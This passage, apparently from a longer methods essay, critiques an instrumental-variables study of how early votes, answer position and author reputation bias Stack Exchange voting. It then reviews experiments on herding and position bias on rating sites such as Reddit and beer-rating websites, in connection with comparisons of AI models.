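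Stack Exchange sorts answers by score, so earlier votes and position have to be modeled together. Dev and colleagues split each question's history at a time T, when its answers had received a set percentage of all the votes they would get by September 2017. They tried 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The two signals are an answer's score and position at T, and the outcome is the score it gains afterwards.

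The paper illustrates this with one question, three answers and 30 votes (20 upvotes and 10 downvotes). With the percentage set at 30%, T falls at the ninth vote.

| Answer | Score at T | Position at T | Score gained after T | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | +4 | 1 | +6 | +10 |
| A2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| A3 | 0 | 2 | +2 | +2 |

The scores at T add up to +3, so the nine early votes must be six upvotes and three downvotes. The 21 later votes add up to +7. A1 leads before T and gains the most after it. Its early score or its top position could have attracted voters, but quality is the confounder, since A1 could also simply be the best answer.

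The researchers rejected instruments based on the question's activity before T (its score, comments and number of answers). A popular question attracts votes both before and after T, so its popularity affects both the instrument and the outcome. They also rejected clock time, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the site's first post, because it can affect later votes directly. For example, an answer posted in 2010 had seven years to collect votes before the researchers downloaded the data.

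The researchers accepted two measures of how early an answer arrived: the time between question and answer, and the answer's place in the order of arrival. If Bob posts the second answer, it has less time to gain votes before T than the first. The researchers argue that coming second affects his later votes primarily through the early score and position. They recognised that experts might answer faster, so they controlled for expertise with the total score of the author's past answers. They acknowledged that this total is a poor measure of expertise and also reflects voters' bias towards reputation.

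For reputation, the researchers compared the estimates from each instrument alone. They could not do this with two signals, which need at least two instruments, so they used both together.

### The estimates for earlier votes and position

With T set at 5% of the votes, the results are as follows.

| Site | Early votes, OLS | Early votes, IV | Position, OLS | Position, IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
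| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Math | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Superuser | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

Dev and colleagues mention the logarithmic transformation only for the reputation models. If the joint model uses untransformed votes, the IV estimate for English means that one extra early vote leads to 0.44 more later votes, compared with 0.80 under OLS.

OLS overstates the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 on English, 2.2 on Math and 2.3 on Superuser. An overestimate is expected because a good answer earns votes both early and late, so the OLS coefficient for early votes includes some of the effect of quality. An error in that coefficient can also bias the coefficient for position, because the early score determines the position.

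For position, the IV estimate is 1.9 times the OLS estimate on English and 1.4 times on Superuser. On Math, the two estimates differ by only 0.013 and their margins of error overlap. With T at 10%, the Math estimates are 0.446 and 0.445, but they differ more at later cut-offs, reaching 0.240 and 0.319 at 30%. The evidence for the paper's general statement that OLS understates position bias therefore comes mainly from English and Superuser.

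The sign of the position estimates is puzzling. In the three-answer illustration, the top answer has position 1, so a positive coefficient would mean that answers further down the page gain more votes. Dev and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. They may have reversed the scale before running the regressions, but they don't mention this in the illustration or in their discussion of the results.

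Even on their interpretation, an answer at the top of the page may gain votes because readers think better of it or only because more people read it. Total votes cannot separate these effects, and the second matters much less in an AI comparison where every voter sees both responses.

As the cut-off T moves from 5% to 30%, the IV estimate for early votes falls from 0.442 to 0.289 on English, from 0.359 to 0.324 on Math and from 0.800 to 0.526 on Superuser. The position estimates fall too. Dev and colleagues infer that the first few votes have an especially strong influence. Part of the decline may be arithmetic, though, because the share of votes still to come drops from 95% to 70%, or by about a quarter. If the model uses plain votes, the estimate would fall by the same proportion even if each remaining voter responded just as strongly. The estimates fell by about a third on English and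 Superuser, but by only a tenth on Math.

Gold badges also have about twice the effect on the English site that they have on the Math site. The researchers suggest that voters may rely more on signals where quality is harder to judge objectively. Superuser fits this explanation less well, because its gold-badge estimate is nearly as high as that for English, even though readers can often test a technical fix by trying it.

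### Limitations the authors state

The reputation model assumes that every voter saw the badges the author had when posting the answer. But an author who had one gold badge that day may have five when someone votes two years later. Dev and colleagues call the assumption conservative because reputation generally rises over time.

The joint model similarly assumes that everyone who voted after T saw the score and position as they stood at T. But each vote changes the score that the next voter sees, and may change the order of the answers. The estimate for early votes is therefore better read as the total effect of a head start, including any effect that later votes have on the votes after them, than as one voter's reaction to the displayed score. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) instead models the context in which each vote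 was cast.

The data also do not record how each voter sorted the page. The researchers assume that voters used the default order, but a reader who sorted answers by date would have seen a different one. The study does not account for influence from outside the site either. A reader who arrives from Google or Twitter may upvote an answer because of what they saw there.

The instruments strongly predict the signals, so they clearly meet the relevance condition. Dev says the key limitation is that the estimates rely on the exclusion restriction and exchangeability.

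## Checks on the instruments, applied to the Stack Exchange study

Data cannot prove the exclusion restriction or exchangeability, but Dev and colleagues published enough figures for a reader to check by hand for some signs that these assumptions fail. Other checks require reanalyzing the data, which are public.

### How strong the instruments are

The usual check on relevance is the first-stage F-statistic. With one instrument, it is the square of the ratio of the first-stage estimate to its standard error. Researchers commonly call an instrument strong if F exceeds 10. *Weak-instrument-robust subvector inference in instrumental variables regression* (2024) traces this rule to a proof that, with one instrument and one signal, a nominal 95% interval contains the true effect at least 85% of the time if the expected F exceeds 10. The paper also cites later work that calls for a higher cutoff.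 *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021), however, argues that ordinary intervals from a single instrument go badly wrong only when confounding is unusually severe. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) calls reporting first-stage diagnostics "not optional" and treats it as part of the case for an instrument.

An Anderson–Rubin interval keeps its coverage no matter how weak the instrument is. To test a candidate effect b, the researcher subtracts b × S from every vote and checks whether the remainder still varies with the instrument. It should not if b is the true effect and the instrument is valid. In the invented arena example, the remainder differs between the two halves by 0.03 − 0.6b, with a standard error of about 0.01. The 95% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.083, the values of b that keep this difference within two standard errors of zero. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) explains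 that the procedure does not require the instrument to be relevant. When F is below about 4, the interval becomes infinitely long because the data cannot rule out a first stage of zero, and a very large effect multiplied by a tiny first stage would fit the votes as well as a small effect would.

Dev and colleagues report low p-values and high t-statistics in their first stages but omit the figures "for brevity". Their margins of error allow a rough estimate of the instruments' strength. With one instrument and the usual formulas, the OLS margin divided by the IV margin cannot exceed the correlation between instrument and signal. For gold badges on English, with past views as the only instrument, the OLS margin is 0.006 and the IV margin is 0.014, so the correlation is at least about 0.4. With 210,338 answers, that implies an F-statistic in the tens of thousands. Answers by the same author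 are not independent, but even if this cut the effective sample a hundredfold, F would still be in the hundreds, so the reputation instruments are not weak.

The instruments provide less usable variation in the joint model of early votes and position. On all three sites, the model's IV margin for early votes is about 12 times the OLS margin. Both instruments measure how early an answer arrived, so they move the two signals in similar proportions. Only about 1% of the total variation in early votes is movement that the instruments can separate from position. With this many answers, that is enough for a precise estimate, but it also means that a small direct effect of timing can cause a large error. Separate F-statistics for the two signals could both be high despite this problem. For such cases, *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*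 (2025) describes a version of the Anderson–Rubin test for one of several signals.

A high F-statistic is evidence of relevance only, and an instrument with an F of 10,000 can still violate the exclusion restriction.

### Whether the instruments agree

If a model has more instruments than signals, the researcher can compare the estimates from different instruments. Valid instruments should give the same estimate, apart from sampling error, if the effect is the same for everyone. The Sargan–Hansen overidentification test formalises this comparison. In its simplest form, the researcher regresses the 2SLS residuals on the instruments and multiplies the R² by the sample size. A large result means that no single effect fits all the instruments. Masten and Poirier (2018) cite the test as a well-known way to refute a model.

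The reputation model has five instruments for one signal, four more than it needs. Dev's dissertation gives the following IV estimates for English, without controls.

| Popularity of past questions, measured by | Score of past posts | Gold badges | Silver badges | Bronze badges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 0.089 | 0.712 | 0.225 | 0.178 |
| Favourites | 0.088 | 0.543 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
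| Score | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| Comments | 0.070 | 0.447 | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| Answers | 0.076 | 0.500 | 0.170 | 0.149 |
| All five together | 0.081 | 0.338 | 0.143 | 0.145 |
| Largest single estimate ÷ smallest | 1.27 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.32 |

For gold badges, the estimates from views and comments differ by 0.265, about eleven times the sum of their margins of error. A formal test would almost certainly reject the model.

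As in the English models with controls, the combined gold-badge estimate is lower than any of the five separate ones. The combined estimate is a weighted sum of the separate ones, with weights that add up to one, so it can fall below all of them only if at least one weight is negative. This can happen when instruments are closely correlated, because the first stage may then give one of them a negative coefficient. The combined estimate is also below every separate one without controls on Math (0.133, against a lowest separate estimate of 0.153) and on Superuser (0.244 against 0.266). The paper's main comparison of gold badges uses the combined estimates with controls, which are hard to interpret as averages.

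The best defence of the instruments is that they may change the reputations of different authors. Readers may care more about a newcomer's first badge than about a veteran's tenth, and past views may matter more for newcomers. The test would then reject even if both instruments were valid, because they would give different local averages. But this defence does not justify the combined estimate, because a negative weight subtracts some authors' effects from the total.

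Agreement between the instruments would not have proved much either, because all five measure the popularity of the same past questions. A flaw in one probably affects the others, so all five could give the same wrong estimate. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) studies intervals that remain valid when some instruments are bad. If at least one of the five were valid on its own and the effect were the same for everyone, the gold-badge effect on English would lie between about 0.44 and 0.73, which excludes the combined estimate of 0.338.

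*Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024), which concerns studies that use genes as instruments, explains that an Anderson–Rubin interval based on several instruments also serves as an overidentification test. The interval contains only the effects that are compatible with every instrument, so it can be short because almost no effect is, rather than because the estimate is precise. For gold badges, an interval that used all five instruments would probably be empty.

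The joint model has exactly two instruments for two signals. 2SLS chooses the two effects that make the residuals uncorrelated with both instruments, so those correlations cannot be used to test whether the instruments are valid. Running the model at six different cut-offs does not make this test possible, since every run uses the same two instruments.

### Which badge voters respond to

Because Dev and colleagues enter one measure of reputation at a time, their models cannot separate the measures' effects. Suppose that each measure may affect votes, with effects β for score, gold, silver and bronze, and that one instrument moves them by π. Holding the controls fixed, the reduced form is

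ρ = β(score)π(score) + β(gold)π(gold) + β(silver)π(silver) + β(bronze)π(bronze)

The estimate is ρ/π(gold) for gold alone and ρ/π(bronze) for bronze alone. Dividing the first by the second gives π(bronze)/π(gold), which doesn't contain β. With past views as the instrument, this ratio is 0.712/0.178, or 4. Gold's coefficient is therefore larger only because past views move the gold count a quarter as much as the bronze count on the transformed scale.

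If voters responded to only one of the measures and the instruments were otherwise valid, all five estimates for that measure should agree, while the estimates for the others could differ. On English, the five estimates agree best for the score of past posts and worst for gold badges. Gold badges also have the widest relative spread on Math and Superuser. No measure passes this check, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the paper's conclusion that gold badges have the strongest influence.

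Dev and colleagues could drop the ranking and treat any of the four measures as a proxy for overall reputation. A direct test of the ranking would include the score and the three badge counts in the same model, using five instruments for the four signals. This would work only if the instruments moved the signals in clearly different proportions, which is doubtful because the signals are closely correlated.

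Researchers have met the same difficulty when using rainfall and other weather as instruments. A review cited in *Profiled Anderson--Rubin Test* (2026) counts 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction in such studies. If rain changes many things, then in a study that uses it as an instrument for one of them, it might also affect the outcome through any of the others.

### Practice, choice of questions and late measurements

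Dev and colleagues rejected the number of past answers as an instrument because practice may improve an author's writing. But the instruments they kept are totals over past answers, and a total grows with the number of answers:

log(total views) = log(number of past answers) + log(average views per question)

In the earlier example, Alice and Bob had each answered 20 questions, with 100,000 readers in total for hers and 5,000 for his. Suppose Carol has answered 400 questions with 250 readers each, the same average as Bob's. Her total is also 100,000, so the instrument has the same value for her as for Alice, even though she reached that total by writing 380 more answers than Bob. If writing those extra answers taught her to write better ones, the instrument affects votes through the quality of her answers.

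The researchers can answer this objection by adding the logarithm of the number of past answers as a control. The remaining variation in the instrument would then reflect almost exactly the average popularity of the questions. They already computed the count as one of their 41 variables, so this would take little extra work. If the estimates changed a lot, that would show that activity accounted for much of the original estimates.

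The average has its own problems, because it may partly reflect the author's ability. Authors choose what to answer, and an able author may prefer questions that many people care about, or know which ones will last. A good answer can also bring readers to the question through search engines and links, which adds to its past views. Either effect would weaken one of the Crowd Dynamics Lab's defences of the instrument, that question popularity "is not affected by any other variable in our system". Most of a question's traffic probably depends on its topic, which limits the second problem. A researcher could avoid that problem by counting only the votes, comments and answers that a question had before the author replied.

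A similar timing problem affects the controls. The model holds constant the current question's views, score, favourites, comments and answers as of September 2017, but much of this activity came after people had voted on the answer. Suppose two questions have 10,000 views each, and one was answered by an author with many badges and the other by an unknown author. If badges attract votes and well-voted answers attract readers, the unknown author's answer may have needed to be better for its question to reach the same number of views. Comparing questions with equal final views can therefore create a link between the instrument and answer quality.

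The controls change the English gold-badge estimate only from 0.338 to 0.382, so this bias may not be large. Dropping the controls would be a poor solution because users whose past answers were popular may also be answering popular questions now. The researchers could instead measure the question's score, comments and answers at the time the user posted the answer. They computed similar dated totals for the joint model.

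### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome is something that the signal cannot have changed but that a faulty instrument would still predict. For the reputation model, a good candidate is the current question's score just before the author posts an answer, because the badge cannot affect votes cast before the answer existed. If authors with popular past questions tend to answer questions with higher scores, the instrument is picking up their choice of questions. Answer length would be a rougher check on whether it also picks up practice, since experienced authors may write differently.

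Passing a placebo test rules out only the problems that would have shown up in the placebo outcome. For example, an author's skill at explaining things might attract votes to the answer without affecting the question's earlier score.

van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, use a group of people instead of a different outcome. They look for a subsample in which the instrument does not move the signal, so any effect of the instrument there must be a direct effect. On Stack Exchange, authors with one or two past answers might serve if hardly any have a gold badge, however popular those questions were. An association between past popularity and current votes in this group could not come from gold badges. It could still come from the displayed score, so the check would test the claim about gold more sharply than the claim about reputation. The researchers would also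 have to assume that the direct effect is the same size among experienced authors.

### Inequality tests

Kitagawa's 2015 test applies when the signal is yes-or-no, as in the arena example. It groups voters by what they know and how they vote, then compares each group's share of voters when names are shown with its share when names are hidden.

| Voter | Names shown | Names hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
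| Knows the names, votes for the famous model | 47% | 14% |
| Knows the names, votes for the other model | 33% | 6% |
| Does not know the names, votes for the famous model | 9% | 39% |
| Does not know the names, votes for the other model | 11% | 41% |

If the instrument is valid and nobody is a defier, showing the names can only add people to the first two rows and remove them from the last two. The change in each row is the share of compliers who vote that way, which cannot be negative. A significant change in the wrong direction shows that at least one assumption is false, but doesn't show which one. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) credits Kitagawa with the first proof that these conditions are sharp, meaning that the data contain no further evidence against the assumptions.

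The test still misses many violations. The smallest change in the table is 27 points, so a logo that directly won the famous model a few extra points would not reverse any of the changes. Violations are easier to detect when there are few compliers, because a small direct effect can then outweigh the expected change.

Reputation scores and badge counts take many values, so the original test does not fit the Stack Exchange study. Recoding gold badges as "none" or "some" would bring back the problem with yes-or-no coding that Andresen and Huber identified. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* extends the test to signals with several ordered values. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (Carr and Kitagawa, 2021) allows for control variables, and its test rejected one of the three applied instruments examined. Continuous signals need other methods, and *Testability of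 Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) compares several in simulations. I expect an inequality test to have little power here because past popularity strongly affects reputation.

### Allowing for a small direct effect

A researcher who doubts the exclusion restriction can relax it and see how much the estimate changes. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, add a direct effect γ of the instrument Z to the model. In the simplest version, the researcher chooses a plausible range for γ. For each value in that range, the researcher subtracts γZ from the votes and reruns 2SLS, then takes the union of the resulting confidence intervals.

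In the arena example, if the direct effect of the logos (γ) is between 0 and 1 percentage point, the estimate is between 0.033 and 0.05. Sampling error widens that interval to about 0 to 0.08. These bounds are only as credible as the range assumed for γ, which has to come from outside the model, for instance from a placebo group.

Direct effects would overturn the Stack Exchange study's headline claim if they accounted for 49% of the reduced form on English, 37% on Math and 55% on Superuser, because the combined gold-badge estimate would then fall to the OLS estimate. If the claim is about gold badges alone, the displayed score and the other badges count as direct routes, and they could easily account for that much. If gold badges stand for reputation as a whole, practice and the choice of questions would have to account for it, which is a much stronger requirement. The paper omits its first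 stages, so readers can express these limits only as shares and cannot convert a guess about the benefits of practice into an error in the estimate.

Another approach, based on work by Nevo and Rosen, assumes only the direction of the bias. Clarke and Matta provide software for both this approach and the method of Conley and colleagues. If able authors have more badges and more popular past questions, ability pushes both the OLS and IV estimates upwards, so the true effect can be no larger than the smaller of the two. On English, that would limit the gold-badge effect to the OLS estimate of 0.195, well below the IV estimate of 0.382, and OLS would overstate the effect.

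The best reply is that OLS may be too low because of measurement error. The researchers had to reconstruct what voters saw, and random errors in a signal pull its OLS coefficient towards zero. To account for the whole gap on English, though, errors would have to make up about half of the variation in the gold-badge measure, even if ability had no influence. The badge counts come from dated records and are probably accurate for the day of posting. The main error is that they leave out badges earned after that day, which later voters saw. This error does not always lower the coefficient, and would raise it if authors who already had many badges gained more of them afterwards.

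### Answer timing as an instrument

The most serious objection to arrival time as an instrument concerns the question's popularity. Dev and colleagues rejected question activity because of popularity, but popularity also affects the two instruments they kept. Popular questions may get faster replies, and only a question with many answers can have a tenth one. The joint model does not control for popularity.

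This could explain why the position coefficients are positive even if position 1 is the top of the page. Suppose three quiet questions have one answer each, and each answer gains 1 later vote. A busy question has three answers, which gain 6, 5 and 4 later votes from top to bottom. On the busy page, each answer gains one vote fewer than the answer above it. But a straight line fitted to all six answers rises by about 1.1 votes per position, because only the busy page has answers in positions 2 and 3.

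The researchers' published code would show whether they reversed the scale instead. If they did not, the estimates have the opposite sign from position bias as they define it, and the claim that OLS understates that bias has no support. Reversing the scale would settle the sign but not remove the influence of popularity. Comparing only answers to the same question would remove it, since those answers share a topic and audience.

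Even on a single page, speed may affect quality. An author who replies within three minutes may write a short or careless answer, while someone who arrives the next day can read the earlier answers and correct them. Experts may also write better answers faster. These effects work in different directions and may partly cancel. The researchers' imperfect control for expertise addresses only the last. A researcher could check whether early and late answers to the same question differ in length or in the number of sources they cite.

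Answers posted after the early-vote cut-off cause another problem. If a question's answers eventually receive 20 votes, the 5% cut-off falls at the first vote. An answer posted after that vote has an early score of zero and less time to collect later votes than earlier answers. If the sample includes such answers, arrival order affects the outcome directly. Restricting the sample to answers that existed at the cut-off would fix this but exclude many late answers.

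The person who asked the question can also accept one answer, which then carries a green tick. In 2017 Stack Exchange generally placed the accepted answer at the top of the page regardless of its score. The researchers reconstructed position from votes alone, so they recorded the wrong position for some accepted answers. An early answer also has more time to win acceptance before rivals appear, and the tick may attract votes of its own. Moving up the page through acceptance is arguably part of the effect the researchers want to measure, but any votes attracted by the tick itself are not. Rerunning the model on questions with no accepted answer would remove the tick, but askers may leave a question open because none of the answers is good, so the result might not apply to other questions.

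## Randomised and natural experiments on rating sites

Some of the doubts about the Stack Exchange instruments would matter less if experiments gave similar results. Dev and colleagues point out that ethical problems and cost often rule experiments out. Several teams have nevertheless hidden names, cast fake votes or shuffled answers at random, and others have found situations in which similar changes happened by chance.

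### Hiding commenters' names

*Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a social news site where users post links and vote on each other's comments. For 89 weeks, each comment had a 5% chance of appearing to a given viewer without its author's username. The experiment covered 6,415 viewers, about 350,000 comments and 12.6 million viewings, about 632,000 of them with the username hidden. The site listed comments in order of time, so showing a username could not increase a comment's votes by moving it up the page.

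On average, showing the name added 0.196 upvotes per 100 viewings (95% interval 0.018 to 0.374), a small increase of about 5%, and had no clear effect on downvotes. This average includes names that attracted votes and names that reduced them. Among the 149 most active commenters, 28 had a name with a statistically significant effect on upvotes, compared with about seven expected by chance.

To find out whose names helped, Taylor and colleagues measured each commenter's reputation as the average score of their comments over the previous few days. They then fitted a model of this form:

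vote = δN + βR + γNR + viewer's usual level + commenter's usual level + everything else

N is 1 if the name appears and 0 if it does not, and R is the commenter's reputation. The slope of votes on reputation is β without the name and β + γ with it. The model includes a separate baseline for each commenter, so it compares a person's comments after good days with the same person's comments after bad days.

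For upvotes, β is 0.424 and γ is 0.163. One more point of recent average score therefore goes with 0.424 more upvotes per 100 anonymous viewings and 0.587 more per 100 viewings with the name. The first figure cannot come from the displayed name, and presumably reflects better comments or livelier topics. The name accounts for the rest of the slope:

γ / (β + γ) = 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.424) = 28%

For downvotes, the two coefficients are −0.129 and −0.199, and the same calculation gives 0.199 / 0.328, or 61%. This result and the previous one are the two ends of the paper's headline range of 28% to 61%.

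The range, including the 61% figure, is a share of one slope, not of all the variation in votes. MIT Sloan (2022) wrote in its press release that identity cues explained "over half of the variance in users' decisions" to vote up or down. That cannot be right, because the whole model, including reputation and the usual levels, explains only 6.8% of the variance in upvotes and 4.2% in downvotes.

The ratio can be interpreted as a share of a slope only if β and γ have the same sign. For upvotes and the number of comments a person has recently written, β is −0.207 and γ is +0.127. Prolific commenters get fewer upvotes per viewing when anonymous, and showing their names offsets part of that. The formula drops the signs and gives 38%, which can't be interpreted as a share because the two effects run in opposite directions.

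Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reran the original script on the original data and reported a range of 15% to 60%. They attribute the changes mainly to their software handling missing values differently, which left 1,441 more observations. The 15% comes from replies, which the original range left out, and combines coefficients of opposite sign, +0.006 and −0.033. For votes alone, the new range is 26% to 60%, almost the same as the original.

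Showing names affected votes through personal ties as well as reputation. If a commenter had recently upvoted everything a viewer wrote, showing the commenter's name added about 2.5 upvotes per 100 viewings by that viewer, because voters were returning favours or supporting friends. For an instrument meant to measure the effect of reputation alone, this would be a direct effect on votes that does not pass through reputation.

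The researchers randomised whether viewers saw names, but not the reputations attached to those names. Someone with good recent scores may also have been on the popular side of a running argument, and regular viewers would know that from the name. Names appeared in 95% of viewings throughout the experiment, so it cannot show how people would vote on a site that hid every name.

### One fake vote

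Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013, *Social influence bias*) randomly added an upvote or a downvote to new comments on a news site to measure the effect of earlier votes on later ones. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An added upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Showing a name raised upvotes by only about 5%.

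Fake downvotes had little lasting effect. They attracted more real downvotes, but also upvotes from people who thought the score unfair, and the two roughly cancelled out. Herding on upvotes appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun".

A fake vote can raise a score by persuading more people to vote or by changing what voters think. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could separate these effects because it observed the same users many times. The fake votes drew in more voters, but they also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. This matters for AI comparisons because a signal that only increased turnout equally on both sides would not favour either model.

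Experiments on Reddit, a much larger news site, gave different results. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) describes a program that picked a new post every two minutes and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. The program cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's final score, and the researchers removed their own vote from the total. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) added a parallel experiment on comments.

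| Experiment | Number of items | How the site ordered them | Final score after a fake upvote | Final score after a fake downvote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News site, comments (Muchnik and colleagues) | 101,281 | By time | +25% | No clear change |
| Reddit, posts (Glenski and colleagues) | 93,019 | Largely by votes | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit, comments (Glenski and Weninger) | 96,486 | Largely by votes | No clear rise in the average | −37.4% |

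The experiments disagree most about downvotes. One possible reason is that a downvote on Reddit lowers the displayed score and can also push the item down the list, where fewer people see it and can correct it. On the other news site, the comment stayed where it was. If position explains the difference, better positions should also have helped upvoted comments on Reddit, but their average did not clearly rise. The sociologist Duncan Watts, quoted by MIT News, suggested that the corrections on the other site might reflect a general habit of positive voting there. Glenski and colleagues call the reason for the difference unclear.

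Averages on Reddit are also easily skewed, because a few posts score in the thousands while most end with 2 or less. A fake upvote left the median post's score unchanged but made posts about 25% more likely to score at least 2,000. The 11% average gain therefore mostly reflects the posts that did well.

The three groups in the comment experiment also differ in size by more than chance can plausibly explain. With equal probabilities, each should contain about 32,160 comments, give or take 300, but 35,704 comments received a fake upvote, 31,830 a fake downvote and 28,952 neither. If comments dropped out of the data at different rates after treatment, the groups are no longer comparable, and the 37.4% fall could be partly an artefact. The groups of posts are close to equal in size, as expected.

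### Whether early votes wear off

A single fake vote might not matter much in the long run if thousands of later voters correct it. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, study this question with a mathematical model and simulations instead of an experiment. Each person in the model has a private opinion r, sees the average rating so far, x, and gives the rating

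R = λx + (1 − λ)r

Here λ is how strongly the displayed average influences that person, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If λ is unrelated to people's opinions, the average eventually settles at the true mean of those opinions, however strong the influence is. The effects of chance in the early ratings then disappear, though this may take a long time.

If people with different opinions are influenced to different degrees, the average settles somewhere else:

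long-run average = true mean − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − average λ)

Suppose half of a product's buyers privately think it deserves 5 stars and ignore other ratings, while the other half think it deserves 2 stars but move 60% of the way towards the displayed average. The true mean is 3.5 stars. The covariance between the private rating r and the weight λ given to the displayed average is −0.45, and the mean of λ is 0.3. The displayed average therefore converges to 3.5 + 0.45/0.7, or about 4.1 stars, and collecting more ratings does not correct the error.

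Influence may also depend on how far the displayed average is from a person's own view. If so, the average can settle at more than one value, and the first few raters may determine which. Suppose half the buyers favour 1 star and half favour 5, and a buyer copies the displayed average only if it is more than two stars from their own opinion. At a displayed average of 2, the first half give 1 star and the second half copy the 2, so the average falls. At a displayed average of 4 it rises, so the same product can end near 1 star or near 5.

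Real choices can diverge in this way too. *Of Songs and Men* fits a model of herding to the results of an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in which 14,341 people could download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw no information about earlier downloads, while the others were divided among separate "worlds" and saw only the download counts from their own world. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

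### The same beer on two websites

In a natural experiment, something other than a researcher assigns the signal more or less at random. Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, found one on two beer-rating websites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. They identified about 250 beers with at least five ratings on each site whose first rating was in the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. Since it was the same beer, its quality could not explain the difference between the sites.

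The second rating was half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first rating had been high. Among beers with at least 20 ratings on each site, the long-run averages still differed by 0.28 standard deviations. These averages appear to include the first rating, which would account for a little of the gap.

The comparison is valid only if it was a matter of chance which site had the high first rating. BeerAdvocate's users are mostly American and RateBeer's are more international, so the two groups might like different beers, and a beer with a high first rating on one site would keep getting high ratings there. Lederrey and West checked whether particular styles or countries of origin tended to get their high first rating on one site. The most common styles and countries were roughly balanced, but the sharpest comparison includes very few beers. All five Russian imperial stouts,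 for instance, had their high first rating on RateBeer.

The timing of the effect is another reason for caution. If the first ratings differ by 3 standard deviations and each later rater moves one sixth of the way towards the displayed average, the second ratings will differ by 0.5, as Lederrey and West found. But the second ratings narrow the gap between the displayed averages to 1.75, so the third ratings should differ by only about 0.3 and the fifth by less than 0.2. Lederrey and West instead found a roughly constant gap over the first five ratings. A lasting difference in taste between the sites would produce that pattern. Early written reviews that continue to influence readers might also produce it, so the pattern does not rule out herding, but the estimate of half a standard deviation may overstate herding's effect.

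### Shuffling the order

Randomising the order of a list shows how position affects votes. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, showed people a list of 100 science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. One group saw a new random order each time, without vote counts. Other groups saw the number of earlier votes, with the stories either in a fixed order or with the most recently upvoted first.

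The researchers modelled the chance that someone votes for a story as the chance that they look at it, which depends on its position, multiplied by the chance that they like it after looking. The top story received about five times as much attention as one in the middle. Displayed vote counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as position and content did.

People who saw vote counts opened fewer stories but voted for a larger share of those they opened, 66% compared with 50%. They may have opened only the stories they expected to like, but Hogg and Lerman conclude that vote counts also changed people's preferences.

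Similarly, *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) randomly shuffled some recommendations in a digital library and a reference manager and found that clicks depended strongly on rank. Both studies mostly concern attention, which matters less when a voter compares only two responses.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, paid people to choose the best answer to questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Each question had either two or eight answers, in random order. When shown eight answers without scores, people favoured those near the top, but when shown only two, they chose the second more often than the first. The researchers could not explain this reversal. The two-answer case is the most like an AI battle, so an estimate of position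 bias from a long list may have the wrong sign there.

A second group saw scores beside the answers, sorted from highest to lowest. The scores were random numbers, but the researchers told participants that they came from earlier voters. This group favoured the top answer even when there were only two, choosing it 58% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for position, the size of the score had no significant effect. The scores may still have influenced people, because the answer with the higher score always came first and only the gaps between scores varied independently of position.

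A change in how Stack Exchange ordered answers allowed a cleaner test of position. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. It then switched to a random order. Burghardt and colleagues used Stack Overflow votes to compare how often the older of two tied answers won a vote before and after the change. They compared only tied answers and left out questions with an accepted answer, so neither the displayed score nor the green tick that marks an accepted answer could explain a difference.

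The older of two answers was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always put it first than when the order was random, and the effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older one won about 45% of the votes between the pair when it always came first and about 35% when the order was random. A random order puts it first half the time, so it must have won about 25% when it came second, which means moving up one place nearly doubled its chance.

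The site did not randomise the date of the switch, and its users and questions also changed over the years. This is less of a concern because Burghardt and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they compared only the six months before the switch with the six months after. An earlier analysis of the same switch found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled pages that had few answers with pages that had many.

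### Past A/B tests as instruments for position

Companies often run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a feature. In *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022) used LinkedIn's past tests of ranking methods as instruments for position. LinkedIn had run these tests for other reasons, so the researchers did not have to show users shuffled pages.

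They chose tests that did not directly change LinkedIn's estimate of what a user would like. For adverts, they used a test of automatic bidding, which changed how much advertisers bid for each place. For the "People You May Know" list, they used changes to the model that predicts whether the other person will accept an invitation, and to the weight of each model in the ranking.

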